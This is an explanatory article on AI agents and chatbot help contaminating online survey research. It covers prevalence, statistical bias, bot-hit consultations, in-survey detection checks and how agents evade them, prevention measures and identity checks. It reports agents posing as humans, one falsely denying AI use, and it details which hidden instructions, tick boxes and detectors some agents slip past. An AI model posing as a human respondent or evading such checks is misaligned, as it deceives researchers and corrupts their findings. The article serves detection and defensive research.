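Studies now agree fairly well that AI agents are uncommon on Prolific, and that most regular ChatGPT users there have used it on a study at some point but rarely do so on any given study. Findings for other platforms differ much more. Gordon and colleagues found agents in 1% or less of submissions on every platform they tested except MTurk, while Zhang and colleagues' corrected rates outside Prolific and MTurk range from about 6% for Verasight to 18% for Qualtrics's panel.

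Running both sets of tests on the same respondents would be the simplest way to explain this. If Prolific's detector cleared most of the respondents who failed Zhang and colleagues' tests, those respondents would be either humans breaking the rules or AI agents that the detector misses. Researchers could then invite a random sample of them to a video call, as CloudResearch did on MTurk, and ask them to do a similar task.

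That would still miss agents that pass every check. Counting them would require a live-panel trial like the one Rothschild and colleagues want, with known agents and a detection team that isn't told which accounts belong to them. The share of these agents that went undetected would supply the term missing from the correction. Zhang and colleagues had to assume this share was zero.

The best next step for measuring AI-assisted answers is to repeat Sehgal and colleagues' chat-history study on a marketplace, covering several AI services and sorting the studies people answered by task. Asking people to install tracking software would be easier, but participants who know they are being watched will behave better than usual. Sehgal and colleagues avoided this problem by using existing records. Repeating the work every six months would also show whether the rate of AI use is rising, which none of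 the one-off surveys can do.

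## How much a given share of AI answers changes a result

Estimates of p range from 1% of submissions on Prolific to around 40% on MTurk in its last months, but a researcher can't tell from p alone how wrong her result is. She also needs to know how AI answers differ from the ones people would have given. For an average, the two combine like this:

observed mean = (1 − p) × human mean + p × AI mean

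The error is therefore p × (AI mean − human mean). Suppose people in the flood study donate $4 of their $10 bonus on average, and AI answers average $7. The observed mean is $4.03 if 1% of submissions come from AI, $4.30 if 10% do, and $5.20 if 40% do. If AI answers also averaged $4, the mean would be right at any p, but it would come from fewer people than the researcher thinks.

Zhang and colleagues asked respondents how ethical it is to use AI on surveys. Those who failed the team's AI tests gave an average rating of 2.47, and those who passed gave 1.04. But on MTurk, removing the 41% who failed lowered the average from 2.33 to 1.22, which means the removed respondents had averaged about 3.9. So a researcher can't measure the AI mean on one platform and use it to correct data from another. MTurk may have had a different mix of agents, scripts and people who pasted text.

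The error in an AI-assisted answer is the difference between that answer and the one the same participant would have given alone. If a participant would have donated $6 alone and donates $7 after asking a chatbot, the error is $1, even if the average person donates $4. The formula overstates the effect on the result when the people who use AI already think much as the AI does, or when they keep part of their own view.

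Researchers rarely know the AI mean, but when answers have a minimum and a maximum, they can still calculate limits on the human mean. Donations here must be between $0 and $10. If the observed mean is $5 and p is 1%, the human mean must be between $4.95 and $5.05, whatever the AI answered. At 10% the range is $4.44 to $5.56, and at 40% it is $1.67 to $8.33, which is too wide to be of much use.

### Weaker and stronger effects

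A treatment effect is the difference between two means, so it mixes in the same way, provided p is the same in both groups:

observed effect = (1 − p) × human effect + p × AI effect

Sehgal and colleagues cite two published projections that point in opposite directions. In one, by Asher and colleagues, AI assistance in 10% of submissions reduces an effect from 0.40 to 0.36 standard deviations. The formula gives the same result if the AI answers show no effect, since 0.9 × 0.40 = 0.36.

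Even a small drop in the effect, from 0.40 to 0.36, makes it harder to detect. A two-group experiment needs about 200 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.40. The number required is inversely proportional to the square of the effect, and (0.40 / 0.36)² is about 1.23, so an effect of 0.36 requires 23% more people, or roughly 245. If the researcher still recruits 200, her chance of detecting the effect falls to about 72%.

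Asher and colleagues calculate in *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* that undetected cheating at the level they observed, about 9%, can increase the required sample by up to 30%. Extra spread in the data could explain why this is higher than the 23% in the 10% example. The participants they identified as cheating outperformed the others by up to 1.5 standard deviations, and a cluster of unusually high scores increases the variance. If AI answers in the 10% example averaged three-quarters of a standard deviation above human ones, the variance would rise by about 5%, and the researcher would need 30% more people.

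Westwood and Frederick made the other projection, in which AI assistance at 4.4% inflates a result by 2.3 percentage points. Under this model, the AI effect would have to be about 52 points larger than the human one (2.3 / 0.044). In the experiment on military strikes, where Westwood's agent exaggerated most, the gap was only 25 points (34 for the agent against 9 for people). At 4.4%, that gap would add 1.1 points to the result, and the gap of about 3 points in his welfare experiment would add 0.1.

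The 52-point gap would be easier to believe if the projection concerned a simple percentage instead of a treatment effect. For example, if 20% of people and 72% of AI answers agreed with a statement, a sample with 4.4% AI answers would overstate people's agreement by 2.3 points. A smaller gap could also produce a large error if AI use were uneven. The original simulation would show which assumption Westwood and Frederick made, but they did not publish their analysis, an omission Rothschild and colleagues object to.

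The table compares AI answers that show no effect with answers that exaggerate as much as Westwood's agent did in the strike experiment.

| Share of AI answers | Effect of 0.40 if AI shows none | Extra participants needed | 9-point effect if AI shows 34 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.396 | 2% | 9.3 points |
| 4.4% | 0.382 | 9% | 10.1 points |
| 10% | 0.360 | 23% | 11.5 points |
| 40% | 0.240 | 178% | 19.0 points |

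If 1% of answers came from AI, the share Sehgal and colleagues observed on Prolific, neither error would matter in most experiments. If 40% did, the researcher could miss a real effect or report it as twice its true size, and she wouldn't know which was more likely without knowing how the AI responds to her treatment.

### When one group uses more AI than the other

Random assignment divides habitual AI users roughly evenly between the groups. It can't prevent one version of a study from sending more people to a chatbot after they have started. When that happens, AI answers can create an effect where there is none:

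false effect = (p in one group − p in the other) × (AI mean − human mean)

Suppose people donate an average of $4 after reading either flood story, while AI answers average $7 in both groups. The district figures are dull, so 15% of the answers in the group that reads them come from AI, compared with 5% in the group that reads about the family. The observed means are $4.45 for the figures and $4.15 for the family's story. The psychologist would conclude that statistics lead people to give 30 cents more than a family's story does.

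Many participants who admitted using AI said they did so when the instructions were unclear, according to *AI-Generated Survey Responses Could Make Research Less Accurate* (Zulkey, 2024). An experiment that compares a clear explanation with a confusing one could therefore produce different rates of AI use in the two groups, which could create a false effect. A larger sample wouldn't remove that effect and would make it look more certain.

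Comparisons between existing groups lack random assignment, so the groups may use AI at different rates. In the survey Zulkey describes, men, Black participants, Republicans, college graduates and newcomers to Prolific were more likely to say they had used AI. Janet Xu, one of the researchers, cautions that these patterns may change as more people start using AI. Suppose AI writes 10% of Republicans' answers and 4% of Democrats', and its answers are 25 points warmer on a 100-point scale than those people in either party write themselves. The apparent gap between the parties then shifts by 1.5 points.

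### Nicer and more similar answers

*Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* (Simone Zhang, Xu and Alvero, 2025) compares text generated by language models with answers from three studies done before ChatGPT's release, so the researchers could be confident that people had written those answers. The AI text was more positive and more uniform, particularly when it described social groups in response to sensitive questions.

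People wrote in more concrete and emotional terms than the models did, and used more dehumanising language about Black Americans, Democrats and Republicans. A study of prejudice that includes AI answers could therefore underestimate hostility. Xu told Zulkey that a workplace survey about diversity might similarly give a false impression that everyone gets along.

The researchers generated the text used in the comparison, so the comparison doesn't measure how much real participants would have changed it before submitting it. In 2024, Xu thought that published studies probably already contained AI answers, but that AI use was not widespread enough to require corrections or retractions.

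It might seem that a researcher could spot homogeneous answers because her data would vary too little. That doesn't always work, because the variance of a mixture also depends on the distance between the two means:

observed variance = (1 − p) × human variance + p × AI variance + p(1 − p) × (AI mean − human mean)²

Suppose human ratings have a standard deviation of 1, AI ratings have a standard deviation of 0.5, and AI supplies 20% of the answers. If the two groups have the same mean, the overall standard deviation falls to 0.92. If the AI ratings average one point higher, the overall standard deviation is 1.00, so the spread of the whole dataset looks normal even though the AI answers are much more alike than the human ones.

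Lower variance also affects Cronbach's alpha, which measures a scale's internal consistency. If AI answers all express about the same moderate attitude, respondents have few real differences, so small random differences between questions matter more and alpha within the AI answers is low. Asher and colleagues found lower consistency among the participants they identified as cheating.

Mixing those answers with human ones can raise alpha, though. If AI answers are more positive than human answers on every question, answers to different questions will correlate across the whole sample because some rows came from AI and others from people. A high alpha in the combined data is therefore weak evidence that the data are free of AI answers.

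Correlations between different scales have the same problem. Suppose two attitudes are unrelated among people, but 10% of answers come from AI and average 1.5 standard deviations higher on both, with the same spread as human answers. The two attitudes will then show a correlation of about 0.17, which would easily be statistically significant in a sample of 1,000. AI answers can also weaken a real correlation. If they have the same means and spread as human answers but are unrelated across the two scales, a human correlation of 0.50 falls to 0.45 when 10% of answers come from AI.

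### How many fake answers flip a poll

In an unweighted poll, the number of fake answers needed to change the leader is easy to calculate. The leader is ahead by the sample size times the lead. If every added answer supports the candidate in second place, that candidate overtakes when

number of fake answers > sample size × lead

In a poll of 1,500 people, a 2-point lead is 30 people, so 31 fake answers for the trailing side would reverse it. If the poll stood at 735 to 705, with 60 undecided, it would then stand at 735 to 736. The fake answers would make up only 2% of the enlarged sample.

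Westwood's range of 10 to 52 for seven national polls in 2024 is consistent with this. In a poll of 1,500 people, 10 answers would overturn a lead of just over half a point, and 52 would overturn one of about 3.4 points. The numbers are small mainly because the race was close. A 2-point lead in a poll this size has a margin of error of about 5 points, so sampling error alone could easily put the wrong candidate ahead.

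Averaging several polls reduces random sampling error, but it doesn't remove the error if someone adds fake answers for the same candidate to all of them. Dartmouth reports that Westwood's agent wrote flawless English even when its instructions were in Russian, Mandarin or Korean, so whoever ran such an operation wouldn't need to know much English.

More fake answers are needed to change which candidate leads a poll if they do not all favour the same one. Without partisan instructions, Westwood's agent favoured the Democrat by 18 points, so 100 of its answers would add a net 18 Democratic votes on average. Overturning a 2-point Republican lead among 1,500 people would take about 167 such answers, a tenth of the enlarged sample. Someone who runs agents only for the money is therefore much less likely to change which candidate leads than someone who is trying to.

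Weighting can raise or lower the number of fake respondents needed to change a result. Pollsters give more weight to respondents from groups that are underrepresented in the sample. If every fake respondent claimed to belong to a group with a weight of three, and the weights stayed the same, 11 could be enough instead of 31. If the group's weight were below one, more than 31 would be needed.

### The 2023 vaping consultation

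Bots sent enough answers to a UK government consultation to reverse its result, but officials removed them in time. The consultation, on plans to restrict smoking and vaping, ran from October to December 2023 and received 118,756 responses. The government judged that bots had submitted 90,835 of them, or 76%. Among the remaining respondents who answered the question on disposable vapes, 79.6% wanted restrictions and 18% did not, according to the UK government's *Creating a smokefree generation and tackling youth vaping consultation* (2024).

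According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026), Nason Maani and Anna Gilmore, writing in *Tobacco Control* in 2026, found that if officials had counted every response, 81.3% would have appeared to oppose the restrictions. If all the bots opposed the restrictions, the mixture formula gives almost the same figure: 0.765 × 100% + 0.235 × 18% = 80.7%. The small difference is probably because genuine respondents could skip the question. By the poll calculation, about 17,200 bot answers would have been enough to put the opponents ahead, less than a fifth of the number sent.

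Nothing in the published evidence shows that a language model wrote these submissions, although The Guardian called them AI bots. All the flagged responses contained only multiple-choice selections, and all but two answered only three questions. The government says that many were duplicates sent at high frequency from a small number of internet addresses. A simple script could have done this, so the 76% is the share of respondents who were bogus, not an estimate of p.

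The share of fake responses also differed greatly between questions. The bots answered so few questions that they could hardly have affected the rest of the consultation, which included 27 text boxes. Anyone reusing such data should calculate the share of fake responses separately for each question.

University of Bath's *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation* (2026) reports that no earlier peer-reviewed study had shown bots interfering on this scale in a government consultation on health policy. The government refused to release the technical and demographic data, so Maani and Gilmore could not check its classification. They thought the pattern suggested a coordinated campaign but could not identify who was responsible. Campaigns can also dominate a consultation without AI. Bot Mutiny notes that in an earlier UK consultation on plain tobacco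 packaging, 665,989 of 668,433 responses came from campaigns.

### Rare traits and small populations

Even a small p can badly distort an estimate of something rare. Suppose the psychologist asks 2,000 respondents whether their home flooded in the past year, and AI agents submit 40 of the responses, or 2%. Of the 1,960 human respondents, about 20 had a flood. Half of the agents say yes, perhaps because flood victims qualify for a longer and better-paid survey. She counts about 40 flood victims and estimates that 2% of homes flooded, about twice the true rate.

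The same agents would barely change her estimate of something common. If 80% of the people own a car and every agent claims to, her estimate is 80.4%. But if she asks the respondents who said they were flood victims how their insurers treated them, half the answers come from agents, even though agents make up only 2% of the whole sample.

Studies of small populations are also vulnerable because there are few real respondents to outnumber the fake ones. If someone sends 1,000 fake responses to an open survey, the fakes make up 1% of the data when 99,000 real people respond, and 91% when 100 do.

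*Fraudulent Online Survey Respondents May Disproportionately Threaten Validity of Research* (Gordon, Fujinaga-Gordon and Sherwin, 2024) describes this happening to a survey of Japanese speakers in the United States. The survey received 69 responses in its first 13 days. After an organisation shared it on Facebook and Instagram, 1,774 arrived in one day. The team suspected fraud in 17% of the early responses and 83% of the later ones. Many were repetitive or didn't fit the questions, so this too is mostly evidence about bogus respondents, not language models.

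Filtering works less well when fraud is more common. The team considered a hypothetical check that catches 90% of fraudulent responses and correctly accepts 90% of genuine ones. If half of all responses are fraudulent, 90% of those that pass are genuine. That share falls to about 69% if 80% of responses are fraudulent, and to 50% if 90% are. The check is equally accurate in each case, but there are more fraudulent responses for it to miss and fewer genuine ones for it to accept.

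Language models were probably involved in a podiatry survey that researchers at the University of Western Australia opened in September 2025. The survey was the first round of a Delphi study, which questions the same group several times to work towards agreement. *Safeguarding Data Integrity in Online Podiatry Research* (Gurr, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) reports that the researchers expected about 60 responses and had 32 after three weeks, but the number rose to 2,334 in the fourth week.

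The team suspected that AI had generated most of the responses. Some had the polished phrasing typical of chatbots, some used American spelling, and in places ten consecutive responses had the same formatting. This is stronger evidence of AI than in the vaping consultation because the team had written text to examine, but it isn't proof. The team also did not report how many responses it attributed to AI. The likely motive was a $20 gift voucher for completing all three rounds. The team had budgeted 1,000 Australian dollars for up to 50 people, and vouchers for 2,334 would have cost $46,680.

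The investigators closed the survey. Two of them independently read and classified every response, and a third settled disagreements. Some suspected fakes were hard to distinguish from real responses because they were well written, had correct local postcodes and came from different internet addresses in Western Australia. Suppose the first 32 responses were all genuine and the other 2,302 were all fake. Even if the investigators kept every genuine response and removed 99% of the fakes, about 23 fakes would remain, or 42% of the cleaned dataset.

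## Checks inside a survey and how well they work

Few teams can read every response as closely as the podiatry researchers did, so most rely on checks built into the questionnaire. A check works only if people and language models respond to it differently. To judge one, a researcher needs to know both the share of AI answers it catches and the share of human answers it wrongly flags (its false-positive rate). Some published tests report only the share of AI answers caught.

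### What each check relies on

Attention checks are meant to catch people who get bored and skim, but a language model processes every word and tends to do better on them than people do. In *How to Detect AI-assisted Interviews in Online Surveys*, Martherus, Podkul and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's agent Operator take a survey 100 times. It passed every attention check, including a question about how often it had ridden a dinosaur to work.

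Comprehension questions can still catch some AI users indirectly. In Xu and Malkin's survey about drones and privacy, only 67.4% of participants suspected of using AI passed a comprehension question, compared with 90.9% of the others. The three chatbots the researchers tried all answered it correctly. Xu and Malkin suggest that some participants had a chatbot write their open-ended answers and then clicked carelessly through the multiple-choice questions themselves.

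Reverse shibboleths rely on models knowing things that most people don't. Operator correctly answered two of the three questions Martherus and colleagues asked every time, and it wrote a Fortran program in all but three runs. But Westwood's agent usually said it couldn't do such tasks, so results from one agent are weak evidence about another. Martherus and colleagues had no human respondents, so they could not estimate how many people would also answer correctly.

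A survey can include hidden instructions, meant to be read only by software, that tell an AI agent to put an irrelevant word in its answer or to copy out its prompt. It can also include an invisible checkbox that only software would tick. None of these checks detected the AI agent Operator, which seemed to read pages much as people do.

Prolific's *How do I prevent AI-generated responses in my study?* advises against hidden text, warning that it doesn't reliably distinguish people from AI and could flag people who use dark mode or assistive technology. For the first point, it cites a 2020 paper, which predates ChatGPT. Zhang and colleagues have since validated two hidden instructions on verified humans and commercial agents. The accessibility warning is harder to dismiss, because their test on 211 people probably included very few who use a screen reader.

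To keep typing records, the survey page logs keystrokes, pasting and sometimes switches to another window. These records can help detect chatbot use because people type their own answers key by key but usually paste in a chatbot's answer all at once.

Automated-traffic scores rely on differences between how software and people browse. Google's reCAPTCHA v3 gives each visit a score from 0 (probably a bot) to 1 (probably human), based on behaviour and the visitor's history. Cloudflare, a web security service, looks at the visitor's internet address and browser. Neither can detect an AI-assisted answer, because a real person is operating the browser.

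Text detectors rely on models choosing more predictable words than people do. The simplest kind runs an answer through a language model, calculates how probable each word was given the words before it, and flags answers whose average probability is high.

Researchers can also ask respondents whether they used AI. When Xu and Malkin ran commercial AI agents through their survey, Perplexity's agent reported using AI in 27 of the 28 surveys it completed, and Claude's did so in 34 of 35. Operator answered that it was human every time, although nobody had told it to. The question is easy to add, but a "no" is very weak evidence that a respondent didn't use AI.

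### Nine agents and eighteen checks

In early 2026, Rilla and colleagues made the broadest comparison of these checks. Their survey asked for five words or phrases that people associate with AI, some ratings, and a short explanation of how much the respondent knew about the subject. They had already given it to 3,242 Prolific participants. Nine AI agents then took it 40 times each, instructed to pose as a person of a given age and gender.

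Three of the nine agents were fully open, meaning anyone can download both the model and the software that operates the browser. Two were mixed, with a commercial model and open software, and four were closed commercial products. The survey had 16 pass/fail checks and two timing measures. The table shows the range of failure rates among the agents in each group.

| Check | Open agents | Mixed agents | Closed agents |
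|---|---|---|---|
| reCAPTCHA v3 | 8–30% | 0% | 0–100% |
| Cloudflare | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Picture that resembles a famous illusion but isn't one | 8–43% | 0–23% | 0–25% |
| Invisible tick box | 50–70% | 80–95% | 3–100% |
| The most effective hidden instruction | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Five other hidden instructions | 0% | 0% | 0–3% |
| Log of attempts to paste | 0% | 0% | 0% or 100% |
| Question about using AI | 0% | 0–40% | 0–8% |

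Each of the nine agents failed at least one check, but no check reliably caught them all. The invisible tick box came closest. Every agent ticked it at least once, though one did so in only 3% of its runs. Cloudflare caught none of the nine, but it stopped another agent that the team had tried and dropped. *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026) likewise found that no single method reliably solves the wider problem of bogus respondents.

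The checks did much better together. The most effective hidden instruction caught all five open and mixed agents in every run. The paste log always caught two of the closed agents, and reCAPTCHA always caught the other two. These three checks alone would have flagged all 360 runs. That is encouraging, but it is easy to pick a successful combination after seeing the results, and these checks might miss an agent that wasn't tested. Zhang and colleagues provide some support for the combination, since they used different agents and also settled on a set that combined hidden instructions, typing and reCAPTCHA.

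Combining checks works because they catch different respondents, so passing one is weak evidence that a respondent would pass the others. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* reports that a hidden instruction caught 16 real participants in the pilot study, only two of whom had low reCAPTCHA scores.

Rilla and colleagues concluded that free text separated agents from people best. They converted the text into embeddings, which are lists of 1,024 numbers, and measured how far each agent's average lay from the human average. The median distance was 21.1 for open agents, 16.9 for mixed ones and 16.0 for closed ones. Differences in timing and ratings were far smaller.

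The comparison favors text over the other measures because the formula adds up squared differences over every number that represents an answer, and text has 1,024 numbers while a rating has one. Spread over 1,024 numbers, a distance of 21.1 is a typical difference of about 0.66 standard deviations on each. The average for 40 people picked at random would be about 5 away from the human average by chance. The agents' text was three or four times that far away, which is clearly different, but this result concerns averages over 40 runs and doesn't show how often someone could correctly classify a single answer.

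Completion time was a poor way to detect AI use. The agents' median times ranged from 69 seconds to more than ten minutes, for a survey that paid people for five minutes' work. Operator took 6.6 minutes on average, while Martherus and colleagues took about 2.5 minutes themselves. Suspected AI users in Xu and Malkin's study tended to be slower than other participants, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. Removing the fastest respondents, a standard way to clean survey data, would therefore miss most of this AI use.

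### What the agents cost

Of the nine agents, three open ones were free, five cost between $0.04 and $0.60 per survey, and one cost $1.81. People earned roughly a dollar for the survey, so eight of the agents would have cost less to run than it paid.

This weakens the argument that agents are too expensive to be worth running. Gordon and colleagues emphasised the engineering work involved, but Rilla and colleagues used ready-made software. Still, their figures don't show that anyone could make money this way at scale. Doing so would also require accounts.

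Agents were cheap to run in 2026, but all eight of the cheaper ones failed at least one check. Zhang and colleagues' tests mostly missed one agent, the only one known to get past a validated set of tests, but it was expensive at $6.23 per survey. The cost argument therefore depends on researchers using good checks, and gives little reassurance to those who use none.

### What typing records catch

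Asher and colleagues estimated from typing records that about 9% of 928 Prolific participants had outsourced their answers, despite measures to deter cheating. According to *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences*, their tool first flagged anyone who pasted text or pressed far too few keys for the length of the answer. The researchers then compared each flagged participant's keystrokes with the final text to see whether the person could have typed it.

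This second step gives much stronger evidence than a count of pastes. It shows that the text came from somewhere else, but not that AI wrote it. The participants involved were more than twice as likely as others to share a location with another participant, so some may have had another person answer for them. They also scored higher than others, so a researcher who judged data quality by performance would have kept them.

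Xu and Malkin looked for repeated copying and pasting. They found one participant who pasted a passage containing "Ask ChatGPT", a label from ChatGPT's website, and deleted those words before submitting, so they appeared only in the log.

Window-switching was much less useful. Xu and Malkin report that frequent switching classified 79.9% of participants correctly, but a rule that flagged nobody would have been right 77% of the time, because their main method flagged only 46 of the 199 participants as suspect.

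A question that Xu and Malkin had included as an attention check turned out to be more informative. It asked participants whom they would like to have dinner with, and 16 of the 46 suspected AI users named a scientist, often Alan Turing or Leonardo da Vinci. Only one of the other 153 participants did, while many chose a relative or a performer such as Taylor Swift. Flagging everyone who named a scientist would therefore have caught 35% of the suspected AI users and under 1% of the others. However, Xu and Malkin tested this rule only on the data in which they found the pattern, and they had no independent proof of who used AI, so researchers should test it on new participants before using it. The rule could also wrongly flag people who are likely to name a scientist, such as physicists.

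### Text detectors

In *Detecting the corruption of online questionnaires by artificial intelligence*, Lebrun, Temtsin and colleagues (2024) found that human readers correctly identified 76% of the time whether a person or an AI had written a survey answer, and called the automatic detectors available at the time "completely unusable".

Some detectors have improved a lot since then. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested three commercial detectors and one open-source one on a large collection of human and AI text. The commercial ones did better, and one of them, Pangram, almost never mistook human text for AI text or AI text for human. It remained largely accurate on passages under 50 words, while the others became less reliable.

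Survey answers can be a harder test for AI-text detectors. In *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026) built a benchmark called ASURRE from three surveys of PhD students, academic researchers and technology workers. All three took place before 2020, so people certainly wrote the original answers. In the survey of researchers, the typical respondent wrote nine words in total.

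Wang and colleagues paired these answers with three kinds of AI text: answers a model wrote from the question alone, real people's answers that the model polished, and answers from an agent that imitated a particular respondent throughout the survey. They scored six detectors by AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random AI response as more machine-like than a random human one. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

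| Type of AI text | Typical AUROC of the better detectors |
|---|---|
| Written from the question alone | 0.79–0.93 |
| A person's answer, polished | 0.55–0.74 |
| An agent imitating a respondent | 0.50–0.65 |

The detectors were good at spotting naive use of AI but close to useless against the agents. One of them, RADAR, scored only 0.25 on fully AI-written answers to the PhD survey, meaning it usually ranked the human answers as more machine-like, so a researcher who relied on it would have excluded mostly people.

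These results don't contradict Jabarian and Imas, because ASURRE did not include any of the commercial detectors they tested. Running Pangram on the imitated respondents would be an obvious next step.

Wang and colleagues had more success detecting agents when they looked at all of a respondent's answers together. People skip optional questions and may follow a long answer with a single word, while the agents were more regular. In the survey of technology workers, the agents answered ten text questions where people typically answered two. A score based on four such habits, calibrated on just five verified human respondents, raised the average AUROC from 0.61 to 0.75.

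Even with an AUROC of 0.75, the score misses most agents at any tolerable false-positive rate. When it wrongly flagged 5% of people, it caught 27.7% of the agents' submissions, compared with 12.0% for the best existing detectors. The score also requires several text boxes per respondent, so it would be little help in the psychologist's flood study, which has only one.

None of these detectors work on ratings or multiple-choice answers. Sehgal and colleagues point out that Prolific's check for chatbot use also covers only open-ended questions.

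### Asking people not to use AI

Researchers can also try to prevent AI use. In the largest trial of such measures, Veselovsky and colleagues asked 720 Prolific participants to summarise a scientific abstract and randomly assigned them to one of nine conditions. Each condition combined a request not to use AI (none, indirect or direct) with an obstacle (none, blocked copying and pasting, or an abstract displayed as an image).

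*Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* found that combining a direct request with the image reduced estimated AI use from 27.6% to 15.9%. Both obstacles and the direct request had significant effects. AI use was about 2% lower with the indirect request, which politely asked people to use their own words, but that request may have had no effect.

The effect of a request alone is less clear. WU Vienna repeats a figure from Prolific that clear reminders can cut AI-assisted responses by more than 60%. Prolific's current guidance cites Veselovsky and colleagues for a fall of about a third, from 10.9% to 7.1%. The fall from 8% to zero in Xu and Malkin's Prolific samples was from four people to none and wasn't statistically significant.

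Less AI use didn't necessarily mean better data. In Veselovsky and colleagues' trial, people who were directly asked not to use AI kept fewer of the abstract's key terms in their summaries. This was also true of the summaries that the researchers classified as human, so having fewer thorough chatbot summaries doesn't fully explain the difference. Honest participants may have avoided the original wording for fear of looking like cheats.

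Xu and Malkin got a worse result on MTurk when they blocked copying and pasting for 51 participants. They estimated that at least 27.5% still used AI, compared with 83.7% without the block, although they had to use different evidence for the two figures. With the block, 29.4% of participants gave useless answers instead, such as "traffic jam" in reply to a question about data policies. These people apparently did not intend to answer properly, with or without a chatbot. Xu and Malkin recommend leaving pasting enabled, but suspect that a block would work better on other platforms.

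Blocking paste also removes one of the most useful signs that someone used a chatbot, and it may make participants less willing to admit it. In Veselovsky and colleagues' trial, only 11 of the 31 people with the clearest signs of AI use said they had used it.

Asking for human answers only may work better on some commercial agents than on people. When Xu and Malkin included this request in their survey, Claude's agent refused to complete it in all 30 attempts. Gemini's agent refused every version of the survey. Perplexity's agent completed it in seven of 30 attempts, but each time it selected the option saying it could not promise to avoid AI. The request takes only one sentence, so there is little reason to leave it out.

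### How many flagged answers come from AI

Even a very good check can flag more people than machines if AI answers are rare. The share of flagged submissions that really come from AI is:

(p × detection rate) / (p × detection rate + (1 − p) × false-positive rate)

Suppose the psychologist's checks catch every AI answer and wrongly flag 2.4% of genuine ones, the rate Zhang and colleagues measured in person. The table shows what she would find among 800 submissions.

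| Contamination rate | AI answers flagged | Genuine answers flagged | Share of flags that are AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8 | 19 | 30% |
| 5% | 40 | 18 | 69% |
| 20% | 160 | 15 | 91% |
| 40% | 320 | 12 | 97% |

If 1% of submissions are AI-generated, about 70% of the ones she flags are genuine. If 20% are AI-generated, only about 9% of the flagged submissions are genuine. She doesn't know the true share, but she can get a clue from the number of flags. If she flags 27 submissions, or 3.4%, most of them are probably false alarms, because she would expect about 19 flags even if nobody had used AI.

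She would do much worse with a weaker check. One that matched the best score on ASURRE, catching 27.7% of agents and flagging 5% of people, would catch two of the eight AI answers and wrongly flag about 40 people. Human readers who correctly identified 76% of both AI and human text would catch six and wrongly flag about 190 people.

A lower false-positive rate helps a great deal. Jabarian and Imas propose that detector users first decide what rate of false accusations they can tolerate, and give 0.5% as an example of a strict limit. At that rate, if the detector caught every AI answer, two-thirds of the psychologist's flags would be correct even if only 1% of answers came from AI. But showing that a check is this accurate takes a large sample. Prolific's detector flagged none of the 124 human-completed surveys in its in-house test, a result still compatible with a true false-positive rate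 as high as 2.4%.

Adding checks raises the false-positive rate. If a survey has 16 checks and each independently flags 1% of human respondents, about 15% of them will fail at least one. Excluding only respondents who fail two or more would reduce the false-positive rate to about 1%, but it would miss agents that fail only one. In Rilla and colleagues' comparison, at least 59% of one commercial agent's runs failed only the paste check.

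### Who gets excluded by mistake

The genuine participants that a check wrongly removes are usually not a random selection, so losing even 19 out of 800 can bias the sample. Prolific warns that simple typing-speed and window-switching checks wrongly flag fast typists and people who work from notes. It also tells researchers not to use its bot check in studies that require accessibility tools. Using the check in a study of disabled people's experiences could exclude the participants the study needs.

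Earlier research has found that text detectors can also be unfair to people writing in a second language. Wang and colleagues checked whether their score had this problem, using country or interface language as a rough guide to who was a native speaker. On their largest survey, it flagged non-native writers less often than native ones. They still recommend comparing flag rates between groups and having a person review each flagged response.

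Excluding participants who used AI can distort a sample even when they are correctly identified. In the survey Zulkey describes, the most common reason for using AI was help expressing thoughts. Dropping everyone who used it for that reason would leave a sample more articulate than the population.

In an experiment, exclusions can even create a false effect. Suppose readers of either flood story would donate an average of $4 if they all answered for themselves, but those inclined to use a chatbot would donate only $2. The dull district figures lead 60 of 400 readers to use one, and the story about the family leads 20 of 400 to do so. If the psychologist detects and removes all of them, the remaining averages are $4.35 and $4.11, a difference of about 25 cents that the stories did not cause. Putting the checks before the story would reduce this problem, because the story couldn't affect who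 fails them, but it would miss people who turn to a chatbot later.

Refusing to pay someone requires stronger evidence than leaving their answers out of an analysis. Prolific says that researchers may consider signs of AI use when deciding whether to exclude data, but that these signs alone are not grounds for rejecting a participant. Rejection costs participants the fee and can damage their record on a platform. Xu and Malkin paid everyone, including the people they suspected.

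### Fixing the rules and keeping the checks secret

The choice of exclusion rule can change a result completely, as it did with Zhang and colleagues' MTurk ratings. A researcher with five checks could apply any combination of them, which gives 32 possible datasets before she varies the cutoffs. If she looks at the results before choosing, she may settle on the dataset that supports her hypothesis, perhaps without realising it.

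She can avoid this by registering the rule before she collects data. It should state which checks she will use, what counts as failing each one, and how many failures lead to exclusion. She should also report the result with and without the excluded participants. If a new kind of agent turns up halfway through the study, she can add a check for it, as long as she reports that analysis separately.

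But registration makes the rule public, and a public check may stop working. The only agent that Zhang and colleagues' tests mostly missed was the one whose designer knew the tests in advance, so keeping checks secret has some value, at least against a skilled and determined opponent.

But secrecy also makes it hard for others to judge the data. Xu and Malkin complain that most papers give few details about how the researchers screened responses, and want reviewers to insist on them. As a compromise, Wang and colleagues described their detector in full, accepting that people might try to evade it, but published only an outline of how they built the agents and offered the rest on request.

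Pre-registration doesn't have to expose the checks during a study, because a researcher can deposit the exact wording under an embargo and release it once data collection ends. Readers could then see that she didn't change the rule. She would need new questions for her next study and would have to try them on people she knows are human before relying on them. That could be a lot of work, since Zhang and colleagues had to discard most of the tests they started with.

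## Verifying who the participant is

Instead of checking the answers, platforms can also check that a known person holds the account. Rilla and colleagues found that AI agents had become cheap to run, and they want platforms to respond with stronger identity and account verification. This makes it harder for one person to run many agents, but it does little to stop a genuine participant from using a chatbot. *How online studies must increase their defences against AI* therefore recommends identity checks against agents that impersonate participants in bulk, and simpler tools, such as logs of pasted text, against people who get help with their answers.

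### What identity checks prove

| Check | What a pass shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Identity document and live selfie | A person who matches a real document was present at the check | Who uses the account afterwards |
| Phone number | Someone controls a working number | Whether that person has other numbers |
| Address or voter record | A person with those details exists | Whether that person is the participant |
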